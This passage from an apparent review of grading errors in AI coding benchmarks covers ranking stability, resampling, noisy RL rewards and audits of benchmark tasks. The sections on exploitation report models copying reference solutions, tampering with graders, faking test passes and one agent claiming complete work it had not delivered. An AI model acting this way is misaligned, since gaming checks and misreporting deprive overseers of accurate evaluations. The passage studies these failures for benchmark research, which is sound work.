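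A much larger difference appears in Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. The benchmark there tests agents that serve simulated customers, rather than agents that write code, but the fault was an ordinary harness fault. To find out what the customer database should contain at the end, the grader replayed the reference solution in the same database and did not restore it. Chen's own harness then graded each attempt a second time, and so examined the reference solution's data instead of the agent's. Chen replayed the recorded actions in a clean database, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

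| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Share of true failures that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |

DeepSeek's agent went from first place to third. Its original lead of 0.3 points over Qwen3.7-Plus was well within chance, whereas the corrected gap of 8.8 points in the other direction is not. The fault had hidden almost the whole difference between them. (It is still unclear which of the top two Qwen agents is better, since they are only 1.2 points apart.)

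Using one pair of error rates to correct two different systems can make a comparison worse. Suppose system A writes correct code in 63% of trials and system B in 60%. The grader passes 10% of wrong code from both, but it fails 20% of A's correct code and only 10% of B's. A then scores 54.1% and B scores 58.0%. Someone who has audited only A and applies its error rates to both gets 63% for A and 68.6% for B. The correction increases B's false lead from 3.9 points to 5.6 because it divides the gap between the raw scores by 0.7, the difference between the grader's pass rates for A's correct code (80%) and wrong code (10%).

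Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this in real data. Two models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. The quantity 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In the more severe of Fiedler's cases, correcting both models with shared error rates produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − a − b separately for each system before trusting a corrected comparison. Someone then has to label a sample of every system's output, which is much of the labelling work that shared rates would have saved.

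Tests are usually better graders than that judge, but Dong and colleagues' results suggest that test error rates aren't the same for every system.

### When a ranking survives

A system's reported score is p + e, where p is its true success rate and e is its false positives minus its false negatives, as a share of all its trials. A worse system outscores a better one only if its e exceeds the other's by more than the true difference in p. If both systems have the same false positive rate a (the share of incorrect programs that pass) and false negative rate b (the share of correct programs that fail), and a + b is below 1, the better system still scores higher, apart from chance, but the gap shrinks.

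A benchmark can contain many errors and still rank models reliably. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found 2,916 wrong labels (6%) in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for image recognition. Removing or correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models on ImageNet or on the smaller CIFAR-10. The paper also raised the share of wrong labels in steps, and found that the ranking could change only once that share was high enough.

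The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard looks less stable. Yu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.82 between the original order and the order after SWE-ABS's corrections, where 1 would mean no change. For UTBoost's smaller corrections, the correlation is 0.98.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the current rankings may not reflect the systems' true abilities. That seems right, but better tests may not produce a more accurate order either. Dong and colleagues found that SWE-ABS's corrections reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of systems that were adjacent in the ranking and not exactly tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8. The systems' scores are so close that almost any change of this size reorders them. The ten best were within 3.6 points of one another, and with 500 tasks a difference has to be about 6.3 points before the researchers' statistical test will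 usually detect it.

Their solution is to replace ranks with tiers, which are groups of systems that the benchmark can't distinguish. Using the original verdicts, 23 of the top 30 systems were in the same tier as the leader, but only five were after the verdicts were corrected. The corrections therefore helped identify the leading group, even though they revealed little about the order of neighbouring systems.

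Grading errors are less likely to change a ranking when the gaps between scores are large. In September 2024, the scores of the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Differences of a few points in the error rate e could hardly have reversed that order.

### Correcting only one kind of error

Suppose two systems each write correct code in 60 of 100 trials. One has 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, and the other has 2 of each, so both score 60%. An audit that removes only the false positives would lower the first system's score to 50% and the second's to 58%, creating an 8-point gap even though the systems perform equally well. An audit that corrects only the false negatives would raise the scores to 70% and 62%, creating the same gap in the other direction.

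The two main corrections of SWE-bench Verified each look for errors in only one direction, so either one read alone gives a misleading picture of the scores. SWE-ABS rechecked passes and lowered the top 30 systems' scores by 14.6 points on average. Aggarwal and Hu rechecked failures on tasks with overly strict tests and found that counting the newly accepted patches would add 33 to 60 tasks to each top-30 system's total, or about 7 to 12 points.

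The corrections can't properly be added together because they use different standards. SWE-ABS relies on the reference solution and Aggarwal and Hu on the written task, so the same patch could be wrong by one standard and correct by the other. Each correction may also be too large. Adding them would leave the average score some 6 points below the original, but a proper correction would need a single standard for both passes and failures.

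Correcting the tests but not the task descriptions is one-sided in another way. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) repaired both in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Its authors first graded the models' old code again with corrected tests, and then had most of the models write new code from corrected descriptions. These are the numbers of subproblems solved:

| Model | Original | Old code, corrected tests | New code, corrected tests and descriptions |
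|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 200 | 273 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

Every model gained from the corrected tests, but GPT-5.5 gained 40 subproblems and Claude Opus 4.8 only 23. GPT-5.5 took the lead after the first correction and lost it after the second, though the differences at the top are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the total gain came with the new descriptions. The formula for q can't capture this part because the problem arises before grading starts. A misleading description can lead a model to write code that is wrong for the intended problem, so repairing the description changes p itself.

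### Measured progress over time

With constant error rates, a benchmark understates progress. If the tests pass 10% of incorrect programs (a = 0.10) and fail 20% of correct ones (b = 0.20), an improvement in the true success rate from 20% to 95% appears as a rise from 24% to 76.5%. Scores also level off below 80%, and one can't tell from the scores alone whether the systems have stopped improving or the tests are failing to detect further improvement.

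Error rates that change can distort scores more. Suppose systems truly solve 60% of tasks and the share of correct code that fails stays at 20%, but the share of wrong code that passes rises from 10% to 30%. The reported score rises from 52% to 60%. If the next system truly solves 70%, and only 10% of its wrong code passes, it scores 59%, so a real gain of 10 points appears as a 1-point decline.

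Error rates may change as systems improve. Better systems reach harder tasks, where unfair tests seem to be more common, but they may also get better at guessing or remembering what the tests require. Their remaining mistakes may be subtler and so harder for tests to catch. There is little evidence on the net effect. METR's finding that maintainers' judgements improve more slowly than test scores suggests that scores are becoming more inflated, but METR considers the trend weak.

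The frequency of unearned passes has varied widely between model generations. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, searched passing attempts at SWE-Bench Pro for evidence that the model had deliberately exploited the evaluation, most often by finding the reference solution in the project's history. Among tasks that all the compared models had passed, the share with at least one such pass rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. Copied code may well be correct, so these passes aren't necessarily false positives, but they distort trends in the same way.

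Fable 5 had passed 49 of the tasks in this comparison, and Luo and colleagues found exploitation on 36 of them, which leaves 13. Fable 5.1 passed only 36, with exploitation on 4, which leaves 32. By the reported verdicts the newer model did worse, while its count of untainted tasks more than doubled. (The comparison started from tasks that Fable 5 had passed, so some decline in total passes was to be expected. The models' access to the internet and to project history also varied between runs.)

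Repairing a benchmark also makes earlier and later scores hard to compare. The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3% in July 2026, and the best on the revised version in October was 99.4%. Newer models, repaired tests, clearer instructions and the removal of 89 tasks all contributed to the increase, but the two scores alone don't show how much each one added. This problem is common. Dong and colleagues examined the documents that accompanied 57 flagship models from seven companies and found that only about a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and harness as the results for the company's previous flagship.

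Regrading old patches with the new tests, as *SciCode-Verified* did, makes old and new scores partly comparable. It can't show how an older system would have responded to the clearer instructions; finding that out requires rerunning the system.

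## Selecting and training code against a faulty grader

Suppose a system always writes wrong code, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests. With one attempt per task, it scores 10%. With ten, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and with a hundred it is above 99.99%. The score rises only because each extra attempt is another chance to hit a gap in the tests.

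Some benchmarks report *pass@k*, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes. With a faulty grader, this score can rise with k even if none of the attempts is correct. A coding tool can likewise hand over an incorrect program if it generates several candidates, tests each one and picks one that passes.

The 65% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Unless its tests are flaky, a grader gives the same program the same verdict every time, so after a rejection, another attempt can pass only if the program is different. If one task in ten had tests that accept anything, and the tests for the other nine caught every mistake, ten wrong attempts at each task would still score 10%. Real benchmarks presumably fall between these two cases.

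Extra attempts do the most damage on hard tasks. Take 100 tasks, of which 50 are easy (each attempt is correct 90% of the time) and 50 are too hard for the system. The tests pass all correct code and 10% of wrong code, and the system submits its first passing program:

| | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a passing program | 50.5 | 82.6 |
| Tasks with a correct submission | 45.0 | 49.5 |
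| Share of passes that are wrong | 11% | 40% |

The score rises by 32 points, but the system solves fewer than five additional tasks. It gets most of the easy ones right on the first attempt, so nearly all the later passes come from hard tasks, where any code that passes is wrong. The share of accepted programs that are wrong therefore rises, even though the false positive rate in the strict sense, the share of wrong programs that pass, stays at 10%. A benchmark that used the same tests for selecting and scoring would report 82.6%, with no sign of a problem.

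### The ceiling on resampling

Let p now be the chance that an attempt at one particular task is correct, with a and b as before the chances that wrong code passes and that correct code fails. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the chance that its submission is correct is

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so with p = 5%, a = 10% and b = 0, the result is 34% however many times the system tries. A stronger model that is right 40% of the time would do better with one attempt and no tests.

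In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this argument to challenge the hope that weak models could match strong ones given enough attempts. They generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 per task for MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. They selected programs using the original tests, then checked whether those programs were correct using the much larger EvalPlus test suites. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its selected programs that failed the EvalPlus tests. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched GPT-4o's performance with a single attempt.

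Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if wrong code does harm. When a wrong submission did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. For some models and levels of harm, it was zero. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, errors accumulated more slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the harm was small relative to the benefit. The researchers could not explain the difference.

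False negatives do less harm than false positives here, because a system can write another program when the tests reject a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues doubted whether tests that reject every correct solution occur in practice. Tests like those for pylint-4551 come close to this, because they import a function whose name doesn't appear in the issue. More attempts help only if one happens to use that name.

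The experiment probably overstates the number of wrong programs, at least on MBPP. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined 2,821 programs that a small model wrote during training and that passed MBPP's original tests but failed the EvalPlus tests. Only 48% were really wrong (95% interval 36% to 60%). In the rest, EvalPlus rejected acceptable code, used invalid inputs or timed out, or the cause was unclear. This lowers the estimated error rates but does not remove the ceiling.

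Later work mostly refines the argument. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of such methods depends on the checker's ROC curve, which shows how many correct answers it must reject to let fewer wrong ones through. That suggests that a very strict checker could get around the ceiling, given enough attempts, but only if strictness really eliminates the false positives. In mathematics, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that a search guided by an imperfect checker eventually did worse than plain repeated sampling. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), however, report in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving as it generated more answers and checked them itself, and that it overtook o1-Preview on reasoning. The two kinds of result are compatible, since Zhao and colleagues also increased the computing used for checking, while Stroebl's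 team kept the tests fixed.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with Stroebl's finding about weak models, which concerns the share of passing outputs that are wrong. That share can be smaller for a strong model even if each of its mistakes is more likely to pass, because it makes far fewer mistakes.

### Test results as a reward

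In reinforcement learning on code, a model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely in future. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If one of those passes is a false positive, training reinforces the wrong program as strongly as the correct one. If the grader fails a correct program, training discourages it along with the wrong ones. If all eight attempts get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

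Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that when the errors are random, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong code is (1 − a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If this gap is above zero, the model improves. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is below zero, the model learns to write wrong code. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems.

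| Wrong code that passes (a) | Correct code that fails (b) | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The theory predicts that any grader with 1 − a − b above zero eventually leads to the same final accuracy, and that grading errors only slow learning. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 training steps, when the scores were still far apart.

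Rad and colleagues also conclude that false positives are especially dangerous, since the model did worse with 70% false positives than with 70% false negatives. Their formula suggests that this depends on the stage of training. When a model is right 13% of the time, the grader passes about 4% of its attempts in the false-negative setting and 74% in the false-positive setting. Rewards vary less in the false-negative setting (σ is 0.19 instead of 0.44), so the gap in advantage between right and wrong attempts is larger and the model learns faster. For these two settings, the difference disappears when the model is right half the time and then reverses, but Rad's model was never right more than 21% of the time.

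Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and found it more tolerant of wrong verdicts. Flipping 20% of verdicts left the score within 1 point of the score without flipping, and flipping 30% lowered it by about 2 points, though the margins of error allow larger losses. Flipping 40% lowered the best score by about 8 points.

Those flips were mild because they reversed the verdicts for a whole group of attempts at once. With 10% of groups reversed, the average learning signal still points the right way. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual attempts instead, the best score was 3.6 points below clean training, compared with 0.9 for whole groups. They also tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but the results can't show which error is worse, because swapping the two rates leaves the learning signal essentially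 unchanged in their set-up.

Models also differ in ways that error rates don't explain. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a mathematics experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% with 40% of the rewards flipped, compared with 76% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although 1 − a − b is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

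### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A weak test doesn't err at random. It accepts the same wrong program every time, so a model can learn to write that program.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies grader errors using sums with decimals, for which the right answer can always be computed. In one experiment, the grader also accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

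In other runs, the grader accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and otherwise reasoned mostly as before, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model began writing code with made-up output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct grader. The false positive rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Consistent false negatives were much less harmful. When the grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as with a correct grader.

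Zhang tested whether the gaps in a real test suite have the same effect. Zhang trained two copies of a small Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with the EvalPlus tests (about 105). Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and fixed the main analysis in advance. The copy with the weak tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training. On new tasks it was only 0.2 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.4 points better to 0.7 worse.

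The model didn't get better at exploiting gaps in the tests. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed roughly flat over 400 steps and didn't grow in a longer run of 800 steps. The model already made the same mistakes before training. Training with the weak tests didn't correct them, but it doesn't seem to have introduced new ones.

The two experiments' results probably differ because a model could reuse Egashira's planted words on every problem, while a gap in the tests for one MBPP task usually helps only with that task. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none trained agents on whole software projects. Zhang's models were also very small,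 and larger ones may find gaps that these missed.

Chambon and colleagues point out that rewarding speed adds another risk, because a fast but wrong program can earn the reward if it passes weak tests.

Developers also use tests to train models without reinforcement learning. They collect an agent's attempts, keep those that pass and train another model to imitate them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, estimates that 6.9% of the attempts checked in one such collection, SWE-smith, were wrong fixes, compared with 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in Open-SWE-Traces. Language models made the final judgements, and the SWE-smith estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewer. Rajan did not measure how much these wrong fixes harm the models trained on them.

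### Passing the tests without delivering the library

An agent can also tailor its code to the tests while it works on a single task. In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it in Angular, a different web framework. The instructions called for a library of components that other programmers could use in their own pages. The grader had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, such as sorting a column. Since a library does nothing visible by itself, the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it.

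The study compared three conditions. Some agents had no access to the tests. Others could run them and see the name and result of each test, but not its code, and their instructions described the tests as an aid and not the goal. A third group had the same access with looser instructions that left out this warning. The researchers then checked whether four functions of the table (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) really ran from the library. Each cell lists three runs:

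| Agent | Access to tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Functions bypassing the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

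The agents without tests built real but incomplete libraries. Eleven of the twelve agents with access to the tests ran them and passed at least 221. The twelfth, a GPT-5.5 run, never ran them and passed 161. In seven of the eleven runs, the demonstration page contained its own copy of functions that belonged in the library. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and had no library, although the agent reported at the end that the work was complete.

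To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run whose page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the tests were fair and the pages behaved as required. But the written task asked for a library, so a pass without one is a false positive. The tests checked only the page's behavior, not where the code was. A demonstration page supplied by the grader would have exposed the missing parts. The researchers wrote such pages for the agents that had no tests, but each library needed its own adapter.

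Access to the tests also helped. In all three runs with the warning, Claude produced a library that passed everything, whereas the agents without tests missed 33 to 74 behaviours. But some quality was lost. All three Claude runs without access included the agent's own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library, while none of the six with access included either. Eighteen runs on one task are enough to show that this can happen, but not to estimate how common it is.

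### How often systems exploit the grader

Most of the wrong code described so far came from a real attempt to solve the task and happened to pass. A system can also pass by exploiting the grader or its surroundings, for instance by finding the answer or interfering with the evaluation. As with leaked answers, such a pass is not necessarily a false positive, because the code may still be correct.

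Deliberate search finds many more gaps in tests than ordinary attempts do. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference solution on 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. Not every difference is an error, and for Sonnet 5.5 the difference affected a case described in the issue on about 22% of the tasks. Both models faced the same tests, so the share of exploitable tasks is hard to interpret without knowing which model was used.

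Exploit rates also vary widely between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 13 leading models used software tools and were graded by scripts. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

Training can make exploitation far more common if the model can alter its own grader. In one experiment in the survey, a small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up exploiting the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In another, only two of eight models learned to exploit the grader through reinforcement learning alone. In one study of agents, better-protected graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks the agents completed.

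## Checking a benchmark before and after its release

Simple checks before release would have caught many of the faults described so far. The table lists seven, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first three can run automatically. For the others, someone has to write code or compare the task's text with its tests.

| Check | Errors it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. The reference solution passes | A broken environment, a test with a wrong expected answer, a faulty reference solution |
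| 2. Unmodified or empty code fails | A grader that accepts almost anything, tests that miss the requested change entirely |
| 3. Repeated runs on the same code agree | Flaky tests, unreliable builds |
| 4. A different valid solution passes | Overly strict tests, missing files that only the reference solution supplies |
| 5. Known wrong solutions fail | Incomplete tests |
| 6. The task states or implies everything the tests check | Hidden requirements |
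| 7. The tests check everything the task states | Incomplete tests, especially those that accept stubs |

The first two checks should be run together, since each catches faulty graders that the other misses. Dan and colleagues ran both on the 642 tasks of their revised SWE-Bench Pro, and every reference solution passed and every empty patch failed. The unmodified code should also fail for the right reason. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests agents on projects in a game engine, the starting project must compile and then fail on the behaviours that the benchmark's makers removed, and a failure caused only by a bad configuration doesn't count.

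Submitting an empty patch is a weak test of whether a system could cheat on a benchmark. Dan and colleagues report that a script could get full marks from the original SWE-Bench Pro harness by leaving the source code alone and replacing the `python3` program with one that prints "PASSED". Grading the patch in a fresh container prevents this.

*SWE-Bench++* (2025) describes a system that generates benchmark tasks from GitHub projects. For the third check, the system builds each environment three times and runs the reference solution three times in separate containers. It keeps a task only if all the results match. Three runs catch the most inconsistent tasks but miss many others. In the earlier example of 50 tests that each wrongly fail once in 200 runs, all three runs would pass 47% of the time.

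The fourth check needs a solution written by someone who hasn't seen the reference. When Dan and colleagues rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote code from the new version, which the team kept only if the code passed the hidden tests. Passing this check is much better evidence than the reference solution passing, but a single attempt can still miss a faulty test. If a test rejects 30% of valid solutions, one such solution passes 70% of the time, and three all pass 34% of the time.

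*ORCA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the fourth and fifth checks for tasks that involve translating data-science code from one library to another. For each task, a second annotator wrote deliberately wrong versions and valid alternatives, and confirmed that the tests rejected the wrong versions and accepted the valid ones. The fifth check covers only the wrong versions that someone thinks of. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, it also accepts a driving route.

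For the sixth check, Dan and colleagues required that the instructions state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but they must not reveal how the reference solution achieves it. The original instructions for one task, from the email service Tutanota, identified the block of error-handling code to edit, which gave away much of the answer. The revised text specifies only which errors the application should report. Such cases were hard to judge, and auditors and engineers often disagreed about them. The engineers rejected the audits' flags on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks, and 26 of the rejected flags claimed that the text gave away the solution.

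The seventh check would have caught a SWE-Bench Pro task about a cache, whose tests covered only failures. A cache that stored nothing would have passed them. The engineers did not write new tests for such tasks, so they discarded 33 of the 34 whose main problem was insufficient tests and added one assertion to the other.

### Tests based on the description

Benchmark makers can avoid some of these problems by writing tests from the task description instead of from one developer's fix, as Datacurve did for DeepSWE. Its tests are meant to accept any code that behaves as the description requires, whatever its internal names and structure. A test like the one for pylint-4551, which imports a function that the task never mentions, would break this rule. DeepSWE's grader saves a list of failed tests, their error messages and the raw output, so an outsider can see why a patch failed.

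According to Epoch AI, the tasks' solutions were never merged into the projects, which makes it less likely that a model has memorised them. Kim checked this for one of the 113 tasks, which asks for a feature called `matchEach` in the ts-pattern library, and found no trace of the feature in the project's code, issues or pull requests.

The design seems to have worked better against overly strict tests than against incomplete ones. Datacurve's own audit found very few errors of either kind, but TestJack later refuted many of the passes. The detailed descriptions may be one reason, because each added sentence removes an ambiguity, which makes the sixth check easier, but also adds a requirement to test, which makes the seventh harder.

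*BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents for both checks. Each of its 56 tasks asks a system to write a web service from scratch, given a written specification and a formal list of the requests the service must handle and the responses it must give. The tests send requests to the running service and do not examine its code.

One agent wrote tests from these two documents, and a review agent threw out any that went beyond them, which left 7,250 tests. Only then did a third agent write the reference solution, so the tests could not be fitted to it. The agents then looked for gaps in the tests:

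1. The test agent proposes a new test and runs it on the reference solution. If the reference solution passes, the agents drop the test.
2. If the reference solution fails, the review agent looks for support for the test in the two documents. If it finds none, it rejects the test.
3. If the documents do support the test, the third agent repairs the reference solution until it passes this test and all the earlier ones. The test then joins the suite.

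When asked to delete something that doesn't exist, some services return code 404 ("not found"), while others return 204 (success) because the item is absent either way. If the documents don't specify which code to return, a test that requires one of them adds a hidden requirement, and the review agent should reject it. The agent rejected 113 tests in this stage, and 640 were added to the suite.

Unlike TestJack, which discards any test that the reference solution fails, BackendForge looks for those tests and treats the documents as the authority. If the review agent misreads the documents, its mistake can become a requirement, because the third agent will change the reference solution to match.

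The new tests lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.4% to 28.6% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 58.9% to 17.9%, which reversed their order. Many of these tests check things that a builder could easily overlook, such as whether one user can reach another user's data. But the scores are very sensitive to the review agent's mistakes, because a service has to pass every test and each task gained about 11 new tests. If 5% (a made-up figure) of the new tests were unsupported and these were spread randomly across the tasks, about 44% of the tasks would contain at least one.

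### Automated audits of tasks

The sixth and seventh checks involve a lot of reading, which language models do cheaply. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which puts a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings into one prompt and asks a model to find contradictions between them. The model counts two findings as one if a single fix would resolve both, and gives each finding a severity and confidence level. In its basic form, BenchGuard doesn't run the code.

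The first test of BenchGuard used ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. BenchGuard found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions name one data file but the reference solution reads another. In a second, the instructions require drugs to be written as SMILES, a text code for molecules, but the grader searches for the drug's ordinary name, so an answer that follows the instructions fails.

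The audit itself discovered the 12 defects, so they can't show how many others BenchGuard missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is a better test because experts had separately revised 17 of 50 tasks. Tu's team broke these revisions down into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of them exactly (83.3%), at a total cost of $14.38. The best single model identified 13 (54.2%).

Pooling the models also increased the number of false alarms. The models produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, including many repeats. Even for the best single model, only 39% of the findings on the revised tasks exactly matched an issue that the experts had fixed. Some of the others were correct. For example, all five models noticed that one reference solution silently leaves out two samples that the instructions never mention, which the experts had not flagged. Tu and colleagues reviewed 272 unmatched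 findings in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates, covering five distinct problems.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave the auditor more freedom. One agent collects a benchmark's files. A second opens them, runs commands, and looks for problems in the instructions, environment and grading. It must cite a file for every finding. It rates problems as major if they make the task unsolvable, and as minor if someone with enough expertise could get around them. In a second mode, the auditor also reads records of agents' attempts at the task.

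This table compares the automated auditors with problems that people had fixed:

| Auditor | Benchmark | Known problems found | Findings that matched a known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, best single model | BIXBench | 13 of 24 (54%) | 39% |
| BenchGuard, five models | BIXBench | 20 of 24 (83%) | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | BIXBench | 15 of 24 (63%) | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 58% |
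| Buchanan and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71% of repaired tasks | 57% |

The last row is probably too favourable, because Buchanan and colleagues used their auditor to help choose the repairs. The figures in the last column probably understate accuracy, because people hadn't found every real problem. Still, a single automated auditor seems to miss about a third to a half of the known problems, and someone has to sort through what it reports.

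Wang and colleagues ran the basic mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them. The rate for coding benchmarks was 14.1%, the second lowest of nine fields. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the 56 major findings they checked. If that rate held for coding tasks, about 10% of them would have a confirmed major problem. If the auditor also missed a third of the bad tasks, as it did with the known problems in Terminal-Bench, the true share would be about 15%. Neither rate comes from a random sample of coding tasks, so this is only a rough check on the 14.1%.

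On average, the auditor's basic mode rated as major only 53% of what the auditor rated as major after reading the agents' attempts. Wang's team considers this overlap substantial. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because a fault such as a changed package may appear only at run time. But an audit done without running anything is likely to miss a lot.

Wang's team also found that removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. This is weak evidence that the tasks were broken, since removing hard but fair tasks would raise scores too.

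### Planting faults in a grader

One can also test the checks by deliberately breaking a grader and seeing which ones detect the fault. Chen did this in October 2026 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the section on scores. Its grader had left the reference solution's data in the database.

Chen used eight checks. Five test whether the grader interferes with what it grades. For example, grading the same attempt twice must give the same verdict, and the order of grading must not affect the verdicts. The other three use attempts whose correct verdict is known: the reference solution must pass, an attempt that achieves nothing must fail, and a harmless difference in spelling must not cause a failure.

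Chen planted seven kinds of fault, including graders that passed everything, ignored the database, or gave verdicts that depended on the order of grading. Chen wrote 21 versions of these faults and tried each in three settings, for a total of 63 combinations. A separate test confirmed that the fault changed the grader's behaviour in 57 of them. The checks caught 54 of those 57 and raised no false alarm on the correct grader.

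All three misses involved the same version, in which the grader suppressed its own internal errors. One check tests what happens when the grader crashes partway through. This grader never appeared to crash, so the check recorded "not applicable". A builder should therefore investigate a "not applicable" result, not count it as a pass.

Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the 95% detection rate doesn't apply to faults in general. The method also didn't work on a second benchmark, whose software gave no way to reconstruct the correct final state from outside. But the checks that take the least work would have been enough to catch the real fault. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check, which is equivalent to an empty patch passing. Chen recommends adding two of the checks to the grader's ordinary automated tests: grading a finished attempt twice,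 and confirming that the agent's final data is still there when grading begins.

### People and models as graders

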